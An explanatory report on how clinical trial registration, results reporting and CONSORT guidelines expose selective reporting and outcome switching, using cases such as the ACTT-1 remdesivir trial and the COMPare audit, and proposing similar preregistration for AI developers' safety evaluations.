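# Clinical trial registration and reporting as a model for disclosing AI evaluations

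## How does trial registration make missing results visible?

A clinical trial is a study in which researchers follow a written plan to assign people to one or more treatments or to none, and then compare their health afterward. Doctors and regulators rely on these trials to decide which drugs work. For about two decades, the people who run trials have had to enter many of them in a registry, a public database that holds each study's plan, any later amendments and often the results. Preregistration is the general name for filing a dated plan, which nobody can change unnoticed, before anyone knows the results. AI companies could make the same kind of commitment about the tests they run on their own products, and medicine is the natural place to look for evidence on how well it works.

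Registration exists because a published report contains only the results its authors included. Even if every line is accurate, the report can mislead readers because they can't tell what else was measured. Sometimes a whole trial is missing from the journals, and sometimes a published trial leaves out one of its outcomes. An outcome is a measurement, such as deaths or days to recovery, that researchers use to judge the treatment. Both omissions are called selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. Outcome switching is a form of selective reporting in which researchers drop, add or re-rank outcomes after fixing the plan and do not say so.

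### Twenty outcomes and a useless drug

A drug that does nothing will sometimes look effective. Researchers conventionally call a difference between two groups "statistically significant" when chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. A single test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive.

Now suppose the researchers measure 20 outcomes, each independent of the others. The chance that all 20 correctly come up empty is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one "significant" result is what remains:

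1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

With five outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%, and with ten it is 40%. If the researchers test 20 outcomes and write their paper about the one that seemed to work, the reader sees a single test passed at the 5% level and has no particular reason to doubt it. To correct for this, she needs to know that they tested 20 outcomes. She could then hold each one to a stricter standard of 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20), which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to just under 5%.

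The 64% figure assumes that outcomes are independent and counts false alarms in either direction. Real outcomes overlap (a patient who recovers sooner will usually also spend fewer days on oxygen), so false alarms tend to occur together and the chance of at least one is lower. The usual test also counts differences in either direction, so only half the false alarms favour the drug, and the chance of at least one spurious benefit among 20 independent outcomes is about 40%. That is still eight times the 5% a reader would assume, and sixteen times the 2.5% chance that a single such test would wrongly favour the drug.

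Medicine's remedy is the primary outcome, the one measurement that researchers name in advance as the main test of the study's question. All other measurements become supporting evidence. This works only if outsiders can confirm that the researchers chose the outcome before they saw the data, which the registry lets them do.

### One trial from protocol to paper

The first Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT-1) tested the antiviral drug remdesivir on adults in hospital with Covid-19 in 2020. Its sponsor, the institution responsible for the trial, was the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The trial's records are public and include a disputed change of primary outcome, so they show most of the registration and reporting system in use.

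A trial starts with a protocol, the full document that sets out how researchers will run and analyse the study. Protocols go through versions. The protocol for the follow-on trial ACTT-2, in NIAID's *A Multicenter, Adaptive, Randomized Blinded Controlled Trial of the Safety and Efficacy* (2020), is 146 pages long and is labelled version 6.0, dated 25 May 2020. An outsider can use numbered and dated versions to test a claim that a rule was in place from the start. In *Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, Piscoya, Ng-Sueng and colleagues (2020) checked such a claim about a separate remdesivir trial in Wuhan, which had stopped early with 236 patients. Its investigators wrote that they had followed termination criteria fixed beforehand, but the reviewers did not find those criteria in the protocol.

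*Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial (ACTT)* (2020), the ACTT-1 record on the US government's registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, became public on 21 February 2020, the day the trial began. From then on, anyone could find out that the trial existed. If remdesivir had failed and the sponsor had never reported the results, the record would have stayed public with an empty results section, and a reviewer collecting every remdesivir trial would have known to ask about it. The record also gives the planned enrolment, which was initially 572 patients, enough to reach 400 recoveries, but the trial enrolled 1,062. Readers can see the difference and look for the reason. This matters because researchers can manufacture a positive result by recruiting until the numbers look good. According to the record, the investigators kept enrolment open until 20 April to be sure of 400 recoveries and to learn more about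 moderately ill patients.

The record also names the primary outcome, which has to be worded exactly because "recovery" might mean leaving hospital or coming off oxygen, measured after two weeks or after four. The current version of the record defines the day of recovery as the first day a patient is in one of the three best categories of an eight-category scale, and the investigators followed patients for 29 days. It also lists more than thirty other measurements, including liver enzymes, blood counts, days on a ventilator and clinical status on each of eight separate days. With that many measurements, a useless drug would have many chances to look effective on at least one of them. Because the record identifies one outcome as primary, readers know which result to check first.

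That line did not stay put. The sequence, pieced together from several sources, ran as follows.

- On 20 February 2020, according to Piscoya and colleagues, the registered primary outcome was the percentage of patients at each level of a seven-point severity scale on day 15.
- On 20 March the investigators replaced the seven-point scale with an eight-point one.
- On 22 March, with 72 patients enrolled, the trial's statisticians proposed time to recovery instead. MDedge's *Outcomes Research in Review* adds that they did not know which patients were receiving the drug and had seen no outcome data.
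- On 2 April the amendment won approval.
- On 19 April enrolment closed, and on 27 April an independent monitoring board reviewed the data, as NIH's *Peer-reviewed data shows remdesivir for COVID-19 improves time to recovery* (2020) records.

When NIAID director Anthony Fauci then announced that remdesivir worked, people on Twitter compared the trial's old and new registry entries. They found that the researchers had changed the primary outcome within the previous two weeks. *Fauci’s announcement of remdesivir trial findings leaves out crucial detail* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2020) relayed this finding, which few mainstream reports had mentioned.

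This was probably not outcome switching. Researchers may depart from a registered plan if they declare and explain the change, and here they did both. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* recounts that the reason came from outside the trial. Other data had suggested that Covid-19 could run a longer course than doctors first thought, which made a single snapshot on day 15 a risky test. The timing also favours the investigators, since the change was approved more than three weeks before the monitoring board's review. Most importantly, day-15 status remained among the listed outcomes, so a reader can look up how the drug did on it. In *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19*, the trial's final report, Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues found that remdesivir also did better on this older measure, with higher odds of clinical improvement at day 15 (odds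 ratio 1.5, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 1.9).

Registry dates show when an entry changed, but outsiders must still trust the investigators' account of what the statisticians had seen. The public entry also seems to have been updated well over a week after the decision, if the Twitter users had their dates right, and the delay made an innocent change look worse than it was. MDedge and the statistics paper both describe the eight-category scale as the original one, so a reader learns of the earlier seven-point version only from the registry's history.

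After the trial come the posted results. ACTT-1 collected its last primary-outcome data on 21 May 2020, which under US law gave the sponsor until 21 May 2021 to report. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT04280705*, the trial's page on a website that compares records with their legal deadlines, puts the actual reporting date at 16 September 2020, so the sponsor was eight months early. Anyone can do this sum for any covered trial, because both dates are on the record. The content of posted results is also less open to choice than the content of an article. Under the federal regulation, which eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) reproduces, the sponsor must supply:

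- the number of people who started and completed the trial in each group
- data for each primary and secondary outcome
- tables of serious adverse events and of deaths from any cause, together with any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a group
- a label on each outcome marking it as primary, secondary, otherwise pre-specified or post hoc, meaning that the researchers thought of it afterwards.

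The journal paper comes last. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment, have a reporting guideline called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what a study report must state. In ACTT-1, Beigel and colleagues randomised 1,062 patients, 541 to remdesivir and 521 to placebo. Median recovery time was 10 days with remdesivir and 15 days with placebo. By day 29, an estimated 11.4% of the remdesivir group and 15.2% of the placebo group had died, but the confidence interval for that comparison ran from 0.52 to 1.03 and so included 1, the value for no difference. The mortality comparison is therefore close to a null result, meaning one that finds no effect, but Beigel and colleagues still reported it in the abstract alongside the faster recovery.

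The abstract also leaves 14 patients out of its counts of serious adverse events without explaining why. The counts cover 532 patients on remdesivir and 516 on placebo, nine and five fewer than the investigators randomised. A paper that follows the CONSORT checklist accounts for such patients in a participant flow diagram, where the numbers have to add up. In the current template from CONSORT (2025), authors start with everyone they assessed for eligibility and subtract those they excluded, with numbers for each reason. For each group, they then fill in how many patients they allocated, how many received the treatment, how many they lost before measuring the primary outcome, and how many they analysed, again with reasons.

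Leaving patients out of the analysis can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 100 people take such a drug and 100 take a placebo, and 40 recover in each group. Of those on the drug, 20 stop taking it because of side effects, and none of the 20 recovers. If the researchers leave those 20 out, the drug group's recovery rate becomes 40 out of 80, or 50%, against 40% on placebo. A reader who has the flow diagram can see that 20 people are missing and recalculate the rate.

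Other items on the CONSORT checklist require authors to explain why a trial ended or stopped, where relevant, to describe the treatment as patients actually received it, and to report all harms in each group. The item on additional analyses requires them to separate the analyses they specified beforehand from those they devised later. All of this still depends on the authors' word, but readers can detect a falsely labelled analysis by comparing the paper with the authors' earlier statement in the registry.

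### How the rules came about

The US Congress made registration a legal duty in 1997. Section 113 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act instructed the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a registry, and *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Reporting* (Sheehan, 2008) gives the sponsors' deadline as 21 days after approval of the protocol. According to the National Library of Medicine, the duty covered only trials of whether drugs work against serious or life-threatening diseases, and only if the sponsor ran them under an Investigational New Drug application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. The library, part of the NIH, launched ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000 to carry out the statute.

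Unpublished trials drew public attention on 2 June 2004, when New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. He alleged that the company had conducted at least five studies of the drug in children and adolescents but had published and circulated only one (CNN/Money, 2004). According to PBS (2004), the other four had failed to show that the drug worked in young people and pointed to a possible increase in suicidal thinking and acts. The suit also quoted a 1998 internal document about a plan to "manage the dissemination of data in order to minimize any potential negative commercial impact."

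GlaxoSmithKline answered that the memo did not reflect its position and that it had acted responsibly. The law firm Reed Smith, in its *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), noted in the company's favour that it had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative and inconclusive ones at medical conventions. No court ruled on the matter. The company settled within three months for $2.5 million and a promise to disclose trial information, while maintaining, according to PsychiatryOnline (2004), that the charges were unfounded and that it wanted to avoid the cost of litigation. The claim of deliberate suppression therefore remains an allegation. But the company's best defence left the underlying problem in place. The regulator had the full set of studies, and a doctor who relied on journals had, on the attorney general's count, one in five. (FDA staff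 write assessments of each drug application, known as reviewer documents, and the agency publishes many of them, which later allowed researchers to measure that difference across many drugs.)

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if its investigators had entered it in a public registry by the start of patient enrolment. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and the editors gave older trials until 13 September 2005 to register. The committee restated the policy in May 2005 in *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005).

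The editors' rule has force because it applies at the start of enrolment, before the sponsor knows whether the trial will succeed. A journal has no leverage over a sponsor that already knows its trial has failed and does not want to publish. But a sponsor that does not yet know the result must register to keep open the chance of publishing a success, so if the trial fails, its record is already public. The rule also covered all types of clinical trial, which made it broader than the 1997 statute.

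A 2005 Maine law required companies that sold drugs in the state to register trials and post results, but the state repealed it in 2011, according to *History, Policies, and Laws*. In 2006 the World Health Organization set 20 minimum items for a registry entry, which FDLI Update (2009) describes as a standard for registries worldwide. On 27 September 2007 Congress enacted the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which widened the range of trials that sponsors had to register and required them to submit results for certain trials. *ClinicalTrials.gov Background* notes that the act also introduced penalties for failing to register or report, though these may not be enforced. The registry opened its results database to the public in September 2008.

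A regulation that took effect on 18 January 2017 filled in the details. Its largest change, in the summary by NIH (2016), was to require results for products that the FDA had not approved, which closed off an obvious hiding place for failed drugs. The main terms in the eCFR text are these:

| Duty | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Which drug trials | Controlled trials of FDA-regulated drugs, except phase 1 (the earliest tests in people) |
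| Registration | Within 21 days after the first participant enrols |
| Results | Within one year of the last data collection for the primary outcome |
| Permitted delay | Up to two further years after the sponsor certifies that it is seeking, or may later seek, approval; extensions for good cause |
| Documents | Protocol and statistical analysis plan, with amendments, submitted with the results; sponsors may redact trade secrets |

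Several of these terms allow late disclosure. The 21 days start at the first enrolment, so a sponsor can obey the law and still break the editors' rule, which requires registration by the start of enrolment. A sponsor that certifies just before its one-year deadline can withhold results for about three years in total. The protocol becomes public only with the results, so during a trial the short registry entry is the only public commitment. For a medical device that the FDA has not yet cleared or approved, the law accepts a dated but confidential plan as registration, and the registry publishes the details only after clearance or approval, unless the sponsor agrees to earlier posting.

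Guidelines for writing up trials developed alongside the law. CONSORT, which covers the report at the end of a trial, first appeared in 1996, with new editions in 2001, 2010 and 2025 (*CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025, abstract). The latest has 30 items plus the flow diagram. Seven of the items are new, according to a summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, and they include data sharing, conflicts of interest and patient involvement (ECRIN, *CONSORT 2025 statement*, 2025). SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), which dates from 2013, covers the protocol written at the start. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and Hopewell, 2025) brought it to 34 items and added a section on open science. Neither guideline is law, and both depend on authors, editors and reviewers to apply them. Used together, they make it easier to compare a trial's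 final report with its protocol, because both documents have to be specific for readers to spot differences.

### The reader of an AI model report

AI developers also test their products and publish results. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluations relevant here look mainly for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or for troubling behaviour, such as deceiving the user. The developer describes its tests in a model report, often called a "system card" or "model card". It also uses some of the results to judge whether a model has reached a risk threshold, which is a level of capability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back.

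Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. A model that fails a task when asked once in plain words may pass when given a code editor and a hundred attempts. Readers learn little from a low score if they don't know what elicitation testers used, just as they learn little from a failed drug trial if they don't know the dose.

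Suppose a developer runs 12 evaluations, each at three levels of elicitation, and its model report gives ten of the 36 results. The other 26 may have been redundant, alarming or produced by broken tests, but a reader cannot tell which and may not even know they exist. For a drug trial, she could compare the report with the registry entry. The equivalent for AI would be a registered plan that states in advance which evaluations the developer will run on a model, how it will run them and how it will score them.

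Drug companies and AI developers have opposite incentives when choosing which results to report. A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, while a developer that wants to release a model is usually better off with a null result, which in a safety evaluation means that the testers found no dangerous capability or behaviour. If each could run a test 20 times and choose which result to publish, the drug company would pick the strongest and the developer the weakest.

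## Has registration stopped researchers from hiding or switching outcomes?

Registration has not stopped outcome switching. In roughly a third of the trials that reviewers have checked, the primary outcome in the paper differs from the one in the registry, and researchers rarely mention the change. But outsiders can now count these changes, which they could seldom do when plans were private. Some evidence also suggests that studies report fewer successes when researchers commit to a plan in advance, though this evidence is harder to interpret.

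### Sixty-seven trials in five journals

The most detailed count comes from COMPare, a University of Oxford project led by the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre. His team examined every trial published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 in five leading medical journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. CONSORT listed all five as endorsing its reporting guidelines, so readers could reasonably expect their papers to report every planned outcome.

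The team looked for a protocol dated before each trial began, but only 29 of the 67 trials had a public one. For most of the others, they used the last entry in the registry's archive from before the start date. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome, and noted any reported outcome that was not in the plan. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. At least two researchers and a senior clinician checked each trial, and the checking took between one and seven hours per trial.

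As Goldacre (2019) reports, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The counts of missing outcomes were as follows.

| Type of outcome | Planned | Reported anywhere in the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary | 818 | 451 | 367 |

The papers also included 365 outcomes that were not in the trials' plans and were not labelled as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. They correctly labelled only about one in seven of all their new outcomes.

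These averages suggest that switched outcomes are hard to spot from the paper alone. A typical trial planned 12 secondary outcomes. Its paper reported about seven of those and added about five others, so readers still saw around 12 results and had no reason to think any were missing.

The 87% figure can mislead, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough to put a trial in that group. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome, which is the more serious fault. Reporting also varied widely between journals. Papers in *NEJM* reported all 28 of their planned primary outcomes, 27 of them correctly labelled as primary, while those in the *BMJ* reported one of four, though from only three trials. COMPare measured whether papers followed the reporting rules their journals had endorsed, not whether the missing results would have changed anyone's view of a treatment.

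### What the editors said

For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a letter for publication that listed the discrepancies. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%). *Annals* published all five of its letters and the *BMJ* published both of its two, at least online. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. *NEJM* rejected all 20 of its letters and *JAMA* rejected all 11.

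*COMPare* gives the editors' reasons alongside the team's answers. The *Annals* editors argued that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship." The team agreed that researchers may change their outcomes (as the remdesivir investigators did), but pointed out that CONSORT requires them to declare and explain the change in the paper.

A clinical trialist made a related complaint in the comments on *Top journals give mixed response*, Retraction Watch's interview with Goldacre. He said researchers should publish unexpected findings and compared the 365 or so additions to Fleming's discovery of penicillin. Goldacre replied that reporting additional outcomes is fine as long as authors label them. Without the label, readers cannot tell that a result may be the best of many.

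*NEJM* and *JAMA* both said they lacked the space to report every outcome. This argument is weak because the papers each included several unplanned outcomes, and the team also accepted results in online appendices. *NEJM* added that interested readers could compare the article with the protocol and the registry. They can, but few doctors will spend up to seven hours checking one paper, and probably most assume the journal has already checked it.

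Some editors objected, with good reason, that registries were unreliable. For one trial, the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, spread over two registry entries and a protocol. Many entries are also too vague to check. In a study of early Covid-19 research, *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications*, only 44% of primary outcomes in registry entries included both a method and a time of measurement, compared with 84% in journal articles. But the protocols that the editors preferred were often unavailable. *Annals* said that it relied mainly on protocols, yet none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial started.

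The strongest objection is that most of the discrepancies did not matter. In correspondence published by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, NEJM's editors repeatedly replied that they had found no "clinically meaningful" discrepancies that needed correcting. They also wrote that they "do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT." The editors may well have been right that many of the missing secondary outcomes had little clinical importance.

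Goldacre's team gave Retraction Watch some counterexamples. In a hepatitis C trial called ASTRAL-1, the researchers had registered the number of patients who stopped treatment because of adverse events as a primary outcome, but the paper listed it as secondary, which encourages readers to give it less weight. The paper on a kidney cancer trial reported four of the ten planned outcomes and disclosed the omission of only two of the other six. The missing measurements included anxiety and depression at six months. These examples show why a reader might want to judge for herself whether a treatment was worse than the paper claimed, though neither shows that it was. She can't make that judgement if the editors have made it for her without telling her.

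### How common switching is elsewhere

COMPare covered six weeks at five prestigious journals, but wider reviews found similar figures. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 studies that had compared registry entries with papers. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. The rate ranged from 0% in a study of 66 trials to 100% in a study of one trial, and half of the studies fell between 17% and 45%.

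The median was higher, at 41%, in the studies that looked only at outcomes registered before the trial began. A likely explanation is that late registration hides switching. Researchers who register after seeing their results can enter the outcome they intend to publish, so the paper will match the registry.

A larger review, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), pooled 70 articles covering 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. The confidence interval for the share of studies with a discrepancy was 29% to 37% for primary outcomes and 50% to 75% for secondary outcomes. The more recent *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a similar rate for primary outcomes, with major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%) from gastroenterology and hepatology journals.

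Some of these changes must be legitimate ones that the authors declared. The 2023 reviewers could not separate these from undeclared changes, because most of the articles they pooled did not report whether authors had disclosed them. But where researchers have checked, disclosure is so rare that separating the two would probably make little difference. In the Covid-19 study, 45 of 102 comparisons showed a discrepancy, and the authors justified none of the 45.

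Frequent outcome changes are more worrying if they are related to the results. Jones and colleagues found eight studies that had examined whether changes favoured statistically significant results. In the median study, half of the changes that reviewers could assess did. Reviewers could not assess the changes in many trials because the papers did not report results for the original outcomes. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where authors tended to omit outcomes with negative findings and add outcomes with positive ones.

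It is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. In the 2023 review, newer articles reported about as many discrepancies as older ones. But the gastroenterology study found lower odds of a discrepancy among trials published in 2020, and a large German study found fewer changes to registry entries among more recently registered trials.

### Changing the plan inside the registry

*Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023), the German study, examines a form of switching that comparing a paper with its registry entry will miss. Most registries let researchers update their entries at any time. Suppose a team registers pain after six months as its primary outcome, changes the entry to pain after three months once the trial is under way, and then publishes the three-month result. The paper will match the current entry,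 and the original plan will appear only in the entry's history.

Holst and colleagues reviewed the full registry histories of 1,746 randomised trials that German university medical centres completed between 2009 and 2017. In 393 of them (23%), the researchers changed the registered primary outcome after the trial began. In 142 (8% of all the trials), they made a major change by adding or dropping a primary outcome or swapping it with a secondary one. The other changes were smaller, such as moving a measurement from 24 hours to 48 hours or adding detail to a vague description.

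They then compared a random sample of 292 trials with the published papers:

- In 120 trials (41%), the paper's primary outcome differed from the latest registry entry.
- In 41 trials (14%), the paper matched the latest entry, but the entry itself had changed since the trial began. Thirteen of these changes were major.
- In total, 161 trials (55%) had a change at some stage, and 67 (23%) had a major one.
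- Of those 161 trials, two disclosed the change in the paper.

In 131 of the 1,746 trials, researchers changed the primary outcome in the registry entry after the paper was published, and in 36 of those the change was major. These edits may be innocent, since a researcher may just be updating an entry she had neglected for years. But a reader who checks only the current entry may be comparing the paper with a plan written after it.

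The comparisons between registry and paper are somewhat uncertain. The study's reviewers often disagreed at first about how to classify them, partly because some papers never clearly named a primary outcome. The finding that almost nobody disclosed a change depends less on these judgements.

Registration is mostly voluntary for observational research, whereas trials are subject to laws and editorial rules. *The BMJ*'s *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 cohort studies, which follow groups of patients who did and did not receive a treatment without assigning it to them. The research teams had all registered within a month of starting, between 2014 and 2016. Sixty of the studies (48%) switched a primary outcome, although one might expect researchers who volunteer to register to be unusually conscientious. Two of the 60 gave an explanation. Of the 57 switches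 whose direction the reviewers could assess, 44 (77%) favoured a statistically significant result.

Only 30 of the 124 registry entries fully specified the primary outcome, including what the researchers would measure, when, and how they would summarise it. An entry that lists only "improvement in symptoms" permits so many analyses that the researchers can choose a favourable one without departing from the plan. The measured rate of switching doesn't capture this freedom, which registration was supposed to remove.

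### Did trials start to fail more often?

If researchers used to choose their best outcome after seeing the data, fewer trials should succeed once they have to name the outcome beforehand. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked for this drop in 55 large heart trials of drugs or dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials but none of the earlier ones on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

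Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop in positive results. The share of trials that used a placebo barely changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so the drop probably wasn't due to more trials comparing new drugs with effective older ones. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Better-run trials should also have been more likely to detect a real benefit.

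Their most persuasive evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half of the later trials might have reported a success, and the results might have looked much as they did before 2000.

Registration may not explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Approvals of new heart drugs began to fall in about 1998, which suggests researchers were running out of effective treatments to test. Patients in later trials may also have received better routine care, which would leave a new drug less room to help.

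A trial registered before publication may have been registered after it started. By the dates in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 18 of the 25 later trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so their investigators can only have registered there partway through. Registration could still have committed them to an outcome before they saw the results, but it can't have shaped the original design.

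The type of outcome also changed. About half of the earlier trials used an indirect measure such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which is easier to improve than survival. Only about four of the later ones did. This change does not fully explain the drop in successes, because the success rate also fell among the trials in the tables that measured deaths or illness directly, from about seven of 14 in the earlier period to one of 21 in the later.

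Finally, two successes in 25 trials are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis of 120 very large trials across medicine, found that 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Low success rates are normal for trials of this size, though 8% is low even by that standard. Registration probably contributed to the decline in heart trials, but nobody can tell from these data how much.

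Some journals offer a format called a Registered Report. Before anyone collects data, reviewers assess the study plan and the journal commits to publishing the paper. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers from the same period. Of the ordinary papers, 96% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the Registered Reports.

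That gap is larger than the one in heart trials, but the two groups of papers tested different kinds of ideas. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a negative result and want guaranteed publication. Even so, only 50% of the Registered Reports that tested new ideas supported their hypotheses. It is hard to believe that psychologists are right about 96% of their hypotheses, so selective reporting and publication must account for much of the difference.

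Registered Reports also leave researchers little reason to switch outcomes, because the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever they find. Trial registration alone doesn't remove the incentive to switch, so it relies on someone noticing.

### Did the checklist improve reporting?

CONSORT aims only for complete reporting, and the record on that is better. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, five of the 30 earlier papers (17%) included a participant flow diagram, compared with 14 of the 25 later ones (56%). About three quarters of the earlier papers named a primary outcome, and all of the later ones did.

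Standards might have risen anyway, so it helps to compare journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) made this comparison in a Cochrane review, *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. The largest gap was in reporting allocation concealment, the precautions that stop researchers from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Papers in endorsing journals described it adequately 45% of the time, compared with 22% in other journals. Journals that endorse a guideline may also be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole gap.

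Many papers are still incomplete despite these gains. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, two expert reviewers rated 119 trial manuscripts and found that 60% reported harms incompletely and 33% did not fully account for their participants.

### Late registration, late results and few penalties

Studies of outcome switching mostly start from published papers, so they miss trials that never reached a journal. FDA reviewers' documents on antidepressants later revealed such trials. The safeguards for unpublished trials are timely registration and the legal duty to post results, but sponsors have often neglected both.

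Late registration was normal at first. Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, examined 152 trials published in the journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Of these, 118 (78%) had begun recruiting before they were registered. Most of those 118 had registered by the committee's September 2005 deadline for older studies, so the late registrations were largely a backlog of older trials.

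Late registration continued after the backlog cleared, however. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, published in 2019, checked 559 papers from a random sample of the medical literature. Only four of the trials were unregistered, so the editors' rule had succeeded in getting nearly all of them registered. But researchers had registered another 92 (16%) after the study was complete, too late for the entry to show what they had planned. A further 74 entries had no primary outcome or an unclear one. Altogether, 30% of the papers had no registered plan that a reader could use to check the main result.

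*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) is the standard early measurement of whether sponsors post results. It covers the first trials subject to the 2017 regulation. By September 2019, sponsors owed results for 4,209 trials. They had posted results for 1,722 (41%) within the one-year deadline and another 964 late, leaving 1,523 (36%) with none. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug companies as for universities and hospitals. Sponsors that ran many trials also did much better than those that ran few, which suggests that some of the failures came from a lack of staff and routine rather than a wish to hide bad news.

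The FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 for a violation, and if the sponsor does not correct it within 30 days of a notice, up to another $10,000 for each day after that (the amounts rise with inflation). It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, over missing results from a kidney cancer trial. By then the law was more than 13 years old, and the FDA had not fined anyone under it.

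In those years, sponsors with overdue reports therefore had more to fear from publicity than from the regulator.

### Who corrects the record?

Public records make it possible to find a discrepancy, but someone still has to look for it and someone else has to act on it. The COMPare team found 58 misreported trials, and journals formally corrected the outcomes of one, a trial of computerised therapy in the *BMJ*. *Annals* corrected another paper's data-sharing statement after the team reported that its authors had withheld their protocol. The journals issued no corrections for the remaining trials, although they published letters about 23 of the papers.

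The researchers were not much more forthcoming. *COMPare*, a companion paper on the replies by Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, reports that 20 teams answered a published letter. Across all 58 trials, only eight teams publicly acknowledged a specific discrepancy.

Some of the others had a reasonable argument. One team said that it had fixed its analysis plan before anyone unblinded the data to see which patients had received which treatment. A change made before then is much less likely to favour the drug than one made afterwards. The COMPare team answered that, under CONSORT, authors should report in the paper any change made after the trial began. Both sides can be right, because the change may have been harmless, but readers need to know about it to judge whether it was.

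The journals also disagreed about whose job it was to check. *NEJM* left it to readers. *JAMA* said that inaccurate registry entries were more a matter for those who oversee the registries. *The Lancet* printed letters and left the authors to respond. As a result, a discrepancy could remain uncorrected in the paper that doctors read, even when it was public, documented and undisputed.

The 2023 review describes a trial in which researchers sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration to help them catch discrepancies before publication, but this made no detectable difference. Another group tested whether a journal could assign one reviewer specifically to look for discrepancies, but that was a feasibility study and does not show whether the idea works on a larger scale.

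Registry staff may have more influence, because they can keep pressing researchers about a problem. In a comment on the Retraction Watch interview, one researcher complained that ClinicalTrials.gov's reviewers had noticed several secondary outcomes missing from an updated entry. The reviewers told the researcher to report any data collected on those outcomes rather than delete them, which the researcher found burdensome for a small study. This is one of the few cases in this literature where someone with authority over the record checked it against the original plan and asked for the missing results.

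The COMPare team considered continuing its monitoring beyond the first six weeks, but gave up the idea because the checking took so long and the journals had rejected most of its letters.

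## What did FDA reviewers' documents reveal that published papers did not?

The COMPare team had no public protocol for most of the trials it checked. FDA staff do similar checks as part of their job, but they have both the protocol and the data. Their files on older antidepressants show that about half of the trials succeeded, although nearly all of them seemed to succeed in the journals.

### What the FDA receives

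A company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States, so the agency can demand information that a journal cannot. The company files each trial's protocol before the trial begins. When it applies for approval, it must report the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials (the middle and late stages of testing), whether or not they went well. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that this prevents companies from hiding a trial from the agency or switching the trial's outcomes.

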